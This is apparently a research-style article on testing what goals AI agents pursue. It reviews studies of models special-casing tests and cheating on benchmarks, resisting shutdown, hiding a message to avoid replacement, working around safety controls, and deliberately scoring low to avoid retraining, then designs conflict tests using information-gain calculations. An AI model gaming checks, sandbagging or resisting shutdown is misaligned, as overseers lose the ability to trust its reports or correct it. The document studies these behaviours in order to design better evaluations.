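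The results count against the explanation that the models wrote special cases only as a last resort after a series of failures. In 16 of 55 runs, the special case was in the first version of the code, before the agent had run any test, and a longer series of failures did not make one more likely. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the models admitted the special case in all 55 runs. They could therefore describe what they had done, which makes simple confusion less likely. Sonnet and Opus never mentioned it without being asked in their 52 runs, though they mostly wrote no text for the user.

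According to the summary in *Reward Hacking*, Claude Mythos Preview exploited the tests in 37.5% of cases on Anthropic's own impossible coding problems when it had no special instruction, and in 20% when it was told not to. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 45% and 37.5%.

Agents also break rules on tasks that they could solve honestly. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined apparent successes on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, and counted those that broke the rules. Claude Fable 5 broke them in 36 of 49 apparent successes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 71 of 104, but the later Fable 5.1 did so in only 4 of 36 and GPT-6 Astra in none of 96. On another benchmark, MCP Atlas, Fable 5 broke the rules in none of its 295 apparent successes. If Fable 5 has an objective of scoring highly by any means, something about MCP Atlas kept the model from acting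 on that objective.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, believes that its prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often models cheat. Cheating also affects METR's measure of ability, which estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

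Training can make a model exploit tests more often. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained GPT-OSS-20B on coding tasks that rewarded it for exploiting the tests, and its rate of doing so on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Other copies were first trained to follow a set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations, but they also learned to exploit the tests. On a different set of short writing tasks, these copies still gamed the evaluation less often than the model that had received only the reward training. The rule therefore still had some effect, but it no longer kept the model from gaming tasks where training had rewarded it for doing so.

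In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests written as maths problems. The copies trained on the rules ended up giving harmful answers about as often as the original model. Their reasoning before 92% of those answers included an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. So a model's stated respect for a rule is weak evidence that the rule determines what the model does.

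### Why did some models resist being switched off?

In 2025, Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* described a conflict between finishing a task and allowing a shutdown. Models worked through maths problems until they were warned that requesting the next problem would switch them off. Some interfered with the shutdown and continued working, sometimes even when they had been instructed to allow it.

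This could be self-preservation. But the models also had two instructions that they could not both follow, with nothing to indicate which came first. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tested these explanations in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They built a similar environment and changed the instructions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version:

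| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The first two figures count anything except immediately continuing to the shutdown as non-compliance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda included attempts to submit answers early or save work, so the figures are not rates of sabotage. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

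If survival had been the models' main goal, they should have resisted more when threatened with being wiped and replaced, and also if the shutdown came after the task, when complying would no longer lose any work. They did not resist in either case. When Gemini failed to comply after an advance instruction, its reasoning also pointed to the task, citing a need to finish or protect its work.

Palisade's researchers replied that they had never attributed the behaviour to a wish to survive, and agreed that it came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks. Their later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The remaining disagreement was about how well clearer wording worked. Palisade found that it reduced resistance but did not always eliminate it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording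 and confirmed that it was less effective than DeepMind's own.

The experiments suggest that unfinished work, rather than survival, is the main cause, but they do not fully separate a drive to finish from uncertainty about priorities. A model with a drive to finish unless clearly forbidden would behave the same way as one that is uncertain which instruction takes priority. The experiments also do not rule out a weak preference for survival, which an explicit order may outweigh without removing, just as a precise cue can hide the contribution of a noisy one. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept this, but consider the environment too sensitive to wording to measure a mild preference.

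One reader objected that a survival instinct had never been the main concern. Being switched off would interfere with almost any task, so a capable model could resist shutdown to finish what it was doing. On this view, compliance with clearer instructions shows only that obedience currently outweighs such reasoning. One of the researchers replied that the model was reasoning about a particular unfinished task, which is not evidence of a general tendency to preserve itself. Experiments with other tasks and less explicit orders could distinguish these possibilities better than more versions of the maths problems.

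*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions how far the original results generalise. It argues that most results from twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. Some models may resist in some situations, but that alone does not show that future models will resist when the result would be catastrophic.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also attributes unwanted behaviour to the task. During internal use, the model worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic judged that these actions served the user's task and not an independent goal. It reached this judgement by reading what the model did, without an experiment to test whether changing the task would change the behaviour.

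### Changing one factor at a time

Rajamanoharan and Nanda changed a few features of a single environment, whereas *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied twelve factors in eleven environments and ran 23 models more than 600,000 times. The study measured "unsanctioned" behaviour, meaning actions people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the model.

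Six of the factors were strategic, which means that they should matter to a system pursuing a goal of its own. These included a threat to replace the model, a conflict between its goals and people's, and whether the action would work. The other six included instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, the date, and the amount of irrelevant material. Because the researchers set each factor at random, they could estimate its separate effect with the formula

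P(unsanctioned action) = σ(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂).

Here b reflects the usual rate for a model and environment, each c is the contribution of one factor, and σ is the function that Brown and Young used for pairs of objects. Adding a fixed amount inside the brackets multiplies the odds by a fixed number. For example, a factor that multiplies the odds by 1.5 raises a rate of 10% to about 14%, and 50% to 60%.

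Järviniemi and colleagues compared the two groups of factors by measuring how much each improved the formula's fit to the data. Suppose the strategic factors alone improve the fit by 60 units, the others alone by 50, and all twelve together by 100. The strategic factors then contribute 60 units if added first and 50 if added last, which averages to 55 of the 100 units, or a 55% share. In the real data, their share was slightly over half, and for most models it was between 30% and 70%. A different selection of factors could have given a different split.

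Goal conflicts and explicit goals had the largest effects among the strategic factors. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, puts each effect at roughly a factor of 1.5 and concludes that earlier examples of bad behaviour partly reflect "genuine misalignment". The paper it summarises is more cautious and avoids the term "misaligned behaviour" because the term implies that the model's values caused the behaviour.

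One environment shows why this caution is reasonable. A user asked an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but often did not when there was one. Many of the models asked the user for clarification, which is a sensible response to a tense situation, so not sending the email does not necessarily show that a model put its own goal first.

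Whether the action would work had only a small effect on what the models did. This counts against the idea that they were mainly trying to bring about a particular outcome. A model that hides a message to prevent its replacement should have less reason to hide it when that wouldn't prevent anything. But Järviniemi and colleagues often conveyed whether the action would work more subtly than they conveyed threats or conflicts, and they don't know whether the models understood it.

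Järviniemi and colleagues also had to search for environments where unsanctioned behaviour occurred, and such a search can create a false effect. Suppose an experimenter writes 100 versions of a story with a threat, each with a true rate of 5%, and runs each 20 times. At least one version will probably show the behaviour four times, a rate of 20%. If the experimenter picks that version, removes the threat and runs it again, the rate will probably fall even if the threat never mattered. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by adjusting their environments with randomly chosen factors and models. Some models also detected that they were in a test, which could have changed their behaviour.

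### When several motives operate at once

Changing one factor may reveal little if several motives support the same action. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson asked the language model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client used its product for mass surveillance. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to the email. It might have done so out of concern about the surveillance, the law, the investors or the company, or because it thought it was following an implicit instruction.

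Replacing the surveillance material with ordinary content reduced the warnings to zero, so the model was responding to something in that material. Removing only the ethical content reduced them to 35%, about three times the drop from any other single change. The rate approached zero only when the researchers removed several possible reasons together. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it reduced warnings from 18% to 13% once other reasons had been removed. This difference is small, but if it is real, adding up the separate effects of each change would not predict it.

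The model's warnings also depended on the recipient. It warned the company's board in 88% of runs, a regulator in 23% and a landlord in 11%. If it had a general desire to expose wrongdoing, it would probably have warned regulators more often, so it seems to have given weight to who had money at stake. When the model explained its choices, it listed many motives at once, and the one it mentioned most often was not the one with the largest effect.

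*How to design environments for understanding model motives*, by Gerson and Aditya, describes a test in which doing well at arithmetic conflicted with being deployed. DeepSeek R1 was told that a score above 50% would lead to retraining instead of deployment. In about 60% of runs it scored 50% or less, although it could answer nearly every question. R1 may have scored low to avoid retraining, or because it thought it had been asked to. The prompt said that the test would determine "whether you can be deployed", and in its reasoning R1 often interpreted this as a request to score low.

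When the researchers clarified the purpose of the test in two ways, the rate fell to 6.5% and 4.2%, close to R1's ordinary error rate. They attribute the low scores to the ambiguous request. But each clarification changed several things at once. One labelled the consequences as information for developers that models should ignore, and the other moved them to a list of past changes. Both may have made the threat less noticeable as well as making the request clearer. Aditya and Gerson recognise the general problem that an experimenter can't always tell what a change to a prompt has changed.

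### Large sets of value dilemmas

Other researchers use thousands of dilemmas to find out which values a model puts first. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) chooses its conflicts using a psychological theory that arranges ten basic human values in a circle. Neighbouring values support similar goals, while values on opposite sides, such as power and concern for everyone's welfare, conflict. The paper uses twelve pairs of values from opposite sides.

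*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model had to favour one value over another, and compared twelve models' answers. When the models disagreed strongly, they violated the developer's written rules 5 to 13 times as often. The paper found that some rules contradicted each other and others were too vague to determine an answer. A difference between two models may therefore reflect different values or different readings of an unclear rule. As in the shutdown experiments, the answers alone don't show which explanation is correct.

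ConflictScope, a 2025 system by Andy Liu and colleagues, automates the whole process. It picks two values from a list, and a language model writes a situation in which an assistant can't fully satisfy both. Another model plays the user, and the system judges from the reply which value the assistant supported. It then ranks the values based on many such choices.

Researchers can rank a model's values by fitting a score to each one, as Brown and Young did for objects in mazes. The scores depend on the scenarios, just as the winning feature in Wolff and Wolff's pictures depended on how much of each feature the picture contained. Honesty will rank higher if the honest answers in the scenarios would cause only mild embarrassment than if they would ruin someone's life.

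The answer format also affects which values a model favours. Liu and colleagues found that models gave more support to protective values, such as avoiding harm, when they chose between fixed options, and shifted towards values such as the user's autonomy in open conversation. Fixed options may show what a model endorses when it has to judge an action, while a conversation shows what it does when someone wants help. *Stated values, revealed habits* recommends describing what models tend to do as habits, because words like "values" can mislead.

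### The order and wording of the options

A model may also favour an option because of where it appears in the list. Suppose a model given two options chooses honesty 90% of the time when honesty is listed first and 40% when it is listed second. An experimenter who always listed honesty first would report a strong preference for it, and one who always listed it second would report a preference for the alternative.

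Showing both orders separates the two effects. If the preference for honesty contributes d and being listed first contributes c, the model chooses honesty with probability σ(d + c) when it is listed first and σ(d − c) when it is listed second. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are 2.20 and −0.41 here, so d is their average, 0.90, and c is half their difference, 1.30. So in this example, position affects the choice more than the preference for honesty does. Without the effect of position, the model would choose honesty about 71% of the time.

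Such effects occur in real models. In 2023, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that reordering the options in multiple-choice questions could greatly change language models' accuracy. In 2024, Röttger and colleagues found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that models' answers to questions about political values changed with small differences in wording, with how the prompt forced a choice, and when models could reply freely. These studies used older models, so the size of the effects may differ now.

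Even moving an instruction can change which demand a model follows. Developers usually put standing instructions in a system prompt, separate text the model receives before the user's messages. In Palisade's tests, models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow a shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt than when it appeared in the user's message. Palisade's researchers had expected models to obey it at least as reliably in the system prompt.

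## How should a set of conflict tests be designed?

One conflict test rarely leaves only one explanation, so the CoinRun researchers needed a second kind of level after they moved the coin. Experimenters who list the rival explanations first can plan both kinds of level from the start and see which questions they can't answer with any level.

### What can a test settle?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out an agent's rewards from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two reasons why this is hard.

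They call the first kind of ambiguity representational. An agent that values four places at 1, 2, 3 and 4 behaves exactly like one that values them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because only the scale differs. In general, multiplying every value by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change the agent's behaviour. An agent that values every place equally is a special case, because it has no reason to prefer any action. It might do anything, so no behaviour can rule it out. Experiments can't remove this kind of ambiguity, but it matters little.

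The second, experimental reason is that two sets of values may predict the same behaviour in the environments tried so far but different behaviour in another. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent that always takes the shortest path to a place x in a maze. It may value only x, or it may also value another place, y, somewhat less and pass through y whenever that doesn't lengthen its route. Moving the walls can distinguish these explanations. In one rearranged maze, the agent goes to y if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. The experimenter then knows that y has some value, and roughly how much. If each step of delay makes a reward worth 20% less to the agent, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or 21%, of x.

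Amin and Singh simulated 10 × 10 mazes with true values from 0 to 10. Their best estimate from a single maze was still off by more than 5 on the worst square. The courier's training corridors leave the same kind of uncertainty about its objective, and tests in new corridors can resolve it.

### Listing the candidates

The list starts with the intended objective. The experimenter then reviews the training situations and adds anything else that was always present when the reward arrived, such as a place, a colour or an object that the agent touched on the way. Fixed movements belong on the list, and so does loss of skill, which can look like the pursuit of a strange goal.

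The device that measures success also needs a conflict test. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that a system trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if the evaluator was right every time during training. A courier rewarded by a scanner might similarly learn to make the scanner register a success.

An agent may also have learned several of these objectives at once. *Team Shard Status Report* (Udell, 2022) describes plans to test whether a CoinRun agent values only coins, coins and a few proxies, or every proxy that went with coins in training. Shard theory, the hypothesis behind the project, mostly predicts the last. An experimenter who listed only single objectives would have to choose one even if the agent valued them all.

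The next step is to write down what each candidate predicts before running the test. A test that Udell reports shows why. OpenAI had trained an agent to make a diamond pickaxe in the video game *Minecraft*, which normally requires gathering wood, making simpler tools and mining diamonds. Its ordinary play could not show whether it valued the pickaxe or the steps towards it. Karolis Ramanauskas gave it a stack of diamonds at the start. The agent punched trees and made basic tools instead of immediately making diamond pickaxes, so it seemed to value the steps.

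Udell points out two problems: the training had rewarded the intermediate steps directly, and the agent was not very competent. A third problem is that a diamond pickaxe needs a wooden handle, so an agent that wanted only pickaxes would also punch trees. Only the unnecessary basic tools count as evidence, and writing a list of predictions would have made that clear.

### Finding situations where predictions differ

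A situation that separates two candidates in theory may not separate them in practice. In a maze that Abdel Sadek and colleagues would call distinguishing, only some of the best ways to pursue the proxy have to be suboptimal for the intended goal. If two equally short paths lead to the corner and the cheese lies on one of them, a mouse that wants only the corner may still get the cheese. In a test maze, every good path to the corner should miss the cheese.

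Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, automated the search for informative situations. They wanted to know which of nine image classifiers best predicted how people recognise handwritten digits. Ordinary digits were little help, because all the classifiers read them well. The researchers therefore started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until one classifier saw, for example, a 7 but not a 3, and another saw a 3 but not a 7. Their score for such a picture is the smallest of four numbers:

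- classifier A's probability that the picture contains a 7
- 1 minus A's probability that it contains a 3
- classifier B's probability that it contains a 3
- 1 minus B's probability that it contains a 7.

Taking the smallest value means that a picture scores highly only if both classifiers are confident and disagree. Golan and colleagues required a score of at least 0.75. Nobody can agree with both classifiers about such a picture, so any answer is evidence against at least one of them.

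Thirty people then rated 720 of these pictures and 100 ordinary digits. Many of the pictures did not look like any digit to them, which counted against both classifiers. A forced choice between 3 and 7 would have hidden this. One classifier predicted people's ratings best overall, but it did worse than several others on the ordinary digits. It also predicted a person's ratings less well than other people's ratings did, so none of the nine classifiers fully explained the ratings. A test of what an agent wants replaces the classifiers with candidate objectives and the person with the agent, and the best candidate on the list may likewise be wrong.

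### How much will a test tell us?

Golan and colleagues would have preferred to choose pictures by how much each was likely to reduce their uncertainty about the classifiers, but this was too difficult for large networks. The calculation is simple for a short list of objectives. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* traces this method of choosing tests to a 1956 paper by Lindley.

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the candidates have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

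H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

measured in bits. Two equally likely candidates have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain of a test is the entropy before the test minus the average entropy after it, with each possible result weighted by its probability.

Suppose a maze agent is equally likely to be seeking a colour, a shape or a place. The entropy over these three goals is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The test offers object A, which has the right colour, and object B, which has the right shape. Neither is in the usual place. The agent chooses A with probability 0.9 if it is seeking the colour, 0.1 if it is seeking the shape, and 0.5 if it is seeking the place.

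If the agent chooses A, the three probabilities become 0.60, 0.07 and 0.33, in proportion to 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. Their entropy is 1.23 bits. If the agent chooses B, the first two probabilities swap and the entropy is the same. The expected gain is therefore 1.58 − 1.23, or about 0.35 bits.

*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) notes that this quantity is also the mutual information between the result and the unknown being studied. We can therefore calculate it more quickly by taking the uncertainty about the result and subtracting the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if we knew the agent's objective. Here A and B are equally likely, so the uncertainty about the result is 1 bit. Knowing the objective would leave 0.47 bits for colour, 0.47 for shape and 1 for place, an average of 0.65. The difference is again 0.35 bits. A good test is one whose result we can't predict now but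 could predict if we knew the objective. This test is weak because it gives a place-seeker no reason to prefer A or B, so we couldn't predict its choice even if we knew its objective.

A better test has three objects, each matching one candidate. If the agent chooses the object that matches its objective with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1, the expected information gain is about 0.66 bits. In a congruent test, all three candidates predict the same choice, so the agent's choice doesn't change their probabilities and the gain is zero.

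Congruent tests are still useful for checking whether an agent has kept its skill. Suppose we add a fourth equally likely candidate, an agent that has lost its skill and picks either of two objects at random, while the other three pick the correct one with probability 0.9. The congruent test now yields about 0.12 bits, all of it about whether the agent still has its skill.

The experimenter should also choose tests as a set. *Simulation-based optimal Bayesian experimental design for nonlinear systems* (2011) shows that the expected gain from two experiments does not always equal the sum of their separate gains. Running the two-object test twice would yield 0.57 bits, less than the 0.71 bits from adding the separate gains, because the second run partly repeats the first. If the second test instead set an object with the right colour and shape against the usual place, and agents followed their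 objectives 90% of the time, the pair would yield 0.83 bits.

Choosing each test after seeing the last result is often better still. Amin and Singh's algorithm repeatedly picks the environment that is guaranteed to rule out the most remaining sets of values. They prove that it needs only somewhat more tests than the best possible strategy. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that choosing demonstrations by information gain reduced uncertainty about the reward in small grid worlds.

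Choosing tests adaptively from the start is risky, however, because the first estimates are poor. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore cycle through all the available environments before picking the most informative one. Their method learned equally transferable rewards from as few as one-fifth as many demonstrations as the alternatives. But it assumes the experimenter knows which features the reward could depend on. If the objective depends on a feature missing from the list, no method of choosing tests will reveal this unless the tests produce results that no candidate objective predicts.

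### Making the choices interpretable

Single-cue tests come before conflict tests, because an agent that can't detect a cue will never follow it. But when the agent has a goal, failing a single-cue test is ambiguous. A courier robot that ignores a blue label in a round lobby may be unable to see the label, or its goal may not involve labels. Warstadt and colleagues avoided this problem by training language models on each feature alone. The robot's designers could similarly train a copy of it, rewarding the copy only for finding labels. If the copy learns quickly, the original could probably see them.

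The difference between the options also has to be large enough for the agent to detect. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as shopping assistants on a simulated website. When one product was 1% cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4o chose a more expensive one over a quarter of the time. Such mistakes were much rarer with a 10% discount. A test of price against brand would therefore show little about whether price affects the model's choices if the prices differed by only 1%.

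Next, the experimenter adjusts the cues until the agent detects them about equally well in single-cue tests, since the agent may follow a label over a competing cue only because the label is large. The set should also include labels of ordinary size, because the agent will encounter those in use. Congruent tests then show whether the agent is still competent in the new surroundings, and a baseline shows how often it would reach each object by accident. In CoinRun, an invisible coin provided this baseline.

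The record needs a "neither" outcome too. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied situations in which a model must either do something harmful or lose a goal it has been given. They split the rate of harmful actions into two factors:

rate of harm = P(the model does one or the other) × P(harm, if it does).

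Suppose a model causes harm in 10 runs out of 100. If it refuses in the other 90, it chose harm in 10% of its decisions. If it refuses in 10 and never reaches a decision in the other 80, it chose harm in half of its decisions, though the overall harm rate is still 10%. In Jaipersaud and Creager's simulated office tasks, low harm rates came mostly from runs that never reached a decision, but a reader who saw only the rates might have thought the model had refused.

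A test should balance where options appear, because an agent may favour one position regardless of what is there. The shopping assistants all favoured the top row of the page but preferred different columns. Telling them to ignore position did not remove the effect. Allouah and colleagues randomised the products' positions in every trial, so they could still measure the other preferences.

Finally, the experimenter repeats the tests on copies trained with different random seeds. Suppose that one training run in five produces a robot with a different objective. A sample of five copies would include no such robot about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), but a sample of 14 would include none only about 4% of the time. If the designers have already decided which robot to install, they need to test that one, whatever the other copies do.

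### From a winner to an exchange rate

A conflict test with two equally accessible objects shows which one the agent prefers, but not how strongly. A graded test measures this by making the preferred object steadily harder to reach until the agent chooses the other one.

Suppose that the leftmost door and the labelled door are equally far away, and the courier chooses the label 77% of the time. The designers then move the label farther away. At 15 extra metres the choice is even, and at 30 the robot chooses the label only 23% of the time. These results fit

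P(label) = σ(1.2 − 0.08 × extra metres),

where σ is the function used earlier for pairs of objects. The exchange rate is 1.2/0.08, or 15 metres: the robot will drive that much farther for a label before it becomes indifferent. A robot with an exchange rate of 200 metres might look much the same in short corridors and behave very differently in a large building.

This works only if the robot prefers shorter distances. A simple check is to give it a choice of two doors with identical blue labels at different distances. If the robot doesn't favour the nearer one, the graded test must use something else that the robot avoids, such as a slow door or a detour around a trolley.

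The experimenter can also measure the strength of a preference by varying the odds of a gamble. In Amin and Singh's idealised version, the experimenter finds the agent's best and worst places, then offers a choice between a third place for certain and a gamble between those two. If the agent refuses a gamble with an even chance of each, the third place is worth at least half as much as the best, on a scale where the worst is 0. The next gamble then offers a 75% chance of the best place. Each choice halves the range of possible values, so seven choices fix the value to within 1%. The experimenter can do this for many places in parallel. But the agent has to understand the odds and always choose the better option, and few trained agents will do both.

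In the discussion under *Team Shard Status Report*, a member of the shard-theory team suggested a test for agents that may value several things. The tester offers the agent several proxies, arranged so that going to one means turning away from another, and then changes which is closer. An agent should never make a detour for a proxy it doesn't value at all, so if it makes one for each proxy in turn, it must value each to some extent.

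A detour to an object is better evidence that an agent values it than a visit on the way to somewhere else, because the agent has to travel further. But an agent may also turn aside by mistake, so the experimenter needs to know how often it takes the same detour when the object is missing. If the agent doesn't take the detour, it may still value the object, but not enough to travel that far. One reader of the proposal doubted whether agents of this kind have values at all, and suggested they may just be collections of simple if-then rules. Varying the distances helps test this, since a fixed rule such as "turn towards anything gold" should not respond sensibly to a change in the length of the detour.

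The last step is to fit a choice model, which combines results from situations that differ in several ways at once. Brown and Young's pairwise scores are one example. Allouah and colleagues used a version for more than two options, called a conditional logit. Each option j has a total score Uⱼ, the sum of contributions from its features, and

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / (exp(U₁) + exp(U₂) + … + exp(Uₙ)).

For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224 to a product's score, and price contributed −1.623 times its natural logarithm. Moving a product to the top row would therefore offset multiplying its price by exp(1.224/1.623), or about 2.1. The same calculation gives 1.9 for GPT-4.1 and 1.17 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models favoured the top row, so a test that recorded only the direction of the preference would have missed the difference in its strength.

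The formula assumes that the contributions add up, which may not hold if, for instance, a robot responds to a label only when it is on a door. To check, the experimenter should fit the formula to some of the situations, use it to predict the rest, and compare its accuracy with how well one batch of the agent's runs predicts another. If the runs predict each other much better than the formula does, the formula is missing something.

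### A plan for the courier robot

Suppose the designers have four candidate objectives: the blue label, the nearest blue object, the leftmost door, and the memorised movement (turn left and stop after ten metres). They also allow for the possibility that the robot gets lost. The table shows four layouts for a corridor with four doors, numbered from the left. The last column assumes that the four candidates are equally likely and the robot chooses the predicted door with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.05.

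| Layout | Blue label | Nearest blue object | Leftmost door | Memorised movement | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label on door 1, start at the lift | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Label on door 3, start at the lift | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 bits |
| Label on door 1, start at the right-hand staircase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.49 bits |
| Label on door 2, blue umbrella stand by door 3, start at the right-hand staircase | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.15 bits |

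The last layout is the most informative because it sends each candidate to a different door. It also changes the most at once, so the simpler layouts help explain a surprising result.

1. Run the first layout in at least 50 new corridors to check that the robot can still deliver.
2. Test each cue alone: a label in a round lobby, and an unlabelled corridor where only position can guide the robot. If it ignores the label, find out whether a retrained copy can use one. Adjust the label's size until the robot follows both cues about equally often when each is alone.
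3. Simulate a robot for each candidate, plus one that wanders and one that values both labels and leftmost doors. Put their choices through the planned analysis, as Scarfe recommends for experiments on perception. Add runs or change layouts until the analysis nearly always identifies the right simulated robot.
4. Run the conflict layouts in random order. Vary the starting point, the labelled door and the distances, so that no candidate's door is usually the nearest.
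5. Record the first door the robot reaches, where it leaves the parcel, and whether it turns back. Count runs without a delivery as "neither". For a baseline, repeat some layouts with the label painted the same colour as the door.
6. Repeat everything on 14 copies trained with different seeds, and on the robot that will go into service. Report each robot separately, not just the average.
7. Move the label 5, 10, 20 and 40 metres farther away than the leftmost door, and find where the choice flips. Then put the blue umbrella stand in a side passage. A robot that cares only about labels has no reason to turn in, so compare its visits with those to an empty passage.
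8. Fit a choice model for each robot, with contributions from the label, other blue objects, the leftmost position, the memorised movement and distance, and give "neither" its own score. Check its predictions on corridors kept out of the fitting.
9. Update the candidates' probabilities and choose the next layout by expected gain. If the robot keeps doing something that no candidate predicts, return to the list instead of picking the least bad candidate.

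The designers should decide in advance when to stop testing. They might stop once one candidate reaches a probability of 95%, or once the remaining candidates would all send parcels to the same door in every building the agent serves.

### The same plan for a language-model agent

The language model in the earlier example has to choose between the labelled door and the scanner beside the leftmost one. Its candidate objectives include following the instruction, keeping a perfect record, choosing the first door listed, and doing whatever the user seems most likely to want.

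1. Start with a congruent version, where the label is on the leftmost door, to check that the model can operate the robot. Include a version with no scanner, to see how often the model chooses the leftmost door anyway.
2. In separate conversations, ask which door has the label, where the scanner is and what the user asked for. Asking during the test itself might draw attention to one of them. Then remove the conflict and check that the model uses each fact: with no label, for example, does it go to the scanner when told only to record the delivery?
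3. Match the descriptions. Mention the label and the scanner equally often, at similar length and in random order. The stakes also need to be comparable. Jaipersaud and Creager had a model compare goals with goals and harms with harms, and fitted a score to each. These scores, simply added, explained over half of the variation in how the model resolved new conflicts between goals and harms. An experimenter could use such scores to choose conflicts that are not lopsided.
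4. Write many versions of the situation, and keep those for which the candidates' predictions differ most. In some of them, state outright that the right door matters more than the record, so that an unclear request can't explain the choice.
5. List the doors in every order equally often, and vary the wording.
6. Count a question to the user, a report of the conflict and an unfinished run as separate outcomes. All three would be "neither", but asking which door to use is often the right response.
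7. Repeat each version many times. Repeated answers show how consistently one trained model behaves, but they can't replace new training seeds, which few outsiders can obtain. Retest after every update: Allouah and colleagues found that one update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its preference from the bottom row to the top.
8. Raise the cost of reaching the labelled door by adding moves or locked doors. A larger penalty for a missed scan would be a worse cost, because the model could reasonably take it as a sign that the user cares more about the record.
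9. Fit the choice model as before, with contributions from the instruction, the scanner, the place in the list and the number of moves.

The language model's plan also needs to compare different ways of presenting the same conflict. Jaipersaud and Creager presented their conflicts as a choice between two letters, as a short story, and as a mailbox in which the model had to find the relevant facts with software tools. In the model they tested, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, adding a fictional setting made the model refuse more often but largely preserved the ranking of conflicts by how likely they were to end in harm. Asking for an action through a tool instead of a written reply raised the rate of harm, and making the model discover the conflict for itself lowered it.

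For the courier, the quick version of a test is a one-line question about which door to choose. The designers could use it to screen hundreds of conflicts, then run the most informative ones with the model driving the robot and reading the labels through its camera. If the two versions rank the conflicts differently, the screening questions poorly predict where the robot will deliver parcels.

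## When do choices point to the wrong goal?

Matching the cues prevents several false results, such as preferences caused by an oversized label, a colour channel the agent doesn't use or an ambiguous instruction. But an experimenter can still infer the wrong goal from an agent's choices, even if the agent detects both cues equally well and chooses consistently.

### Beliefs that look like goals

Suppose the courier robot drives to the leftmost door in a conflict test. It may value that door, or it may want the blue label and expect to find it there, as it always did in training. A choice depends both on what an agent values and on what it thinks each option will bring. In the simplest model, the appeal of a door is

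P(the label is there) × value of the label + value of the door itself.

A robot might value only the label, at 1, and believe it has a 0.9 chance of finding it at the leftmost door and a 0.1 chance at the third, so the doors' appeals are 0.9 and 0.1. A second robot might place no value on labels but value the leftmost door itself at 0.9 and the third at 0.1. Both robots will make the same choice and drive the same extra distance to reach the leftmost door, so a graded test can't distinguish them either.

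New evidence should change the first robot's choice but not the second's. If the robot can see the label on the third door before it sets off, the first robot's probabilities become 0 and 1, and it should go to the third door. If the label is hidden until the last few metres of the corridor, the robot must choose from its expectation alone, so the designers should check what it can see from where it chooses. They should also watch whether it turns back at the leftmost door.

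If a robot sees the label and still goes left, its goal is probably to reach the left door. Its goal could also be to reach the label, but it may be very bad at using what it sees to get there.

### Can behaviour separate goals from mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never settle this kind of question. They were concerned with machines that infer what people want, but the argument applies to any agent. It begins with three premises:

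1. Behaviour has two sources. A reward function, R, specifies what the agent values, and a planner, p, turns R into a policy, π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all the agent's biases, false beliefs and limits.
2. An observer can learn only π. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so more tests would add nothing.
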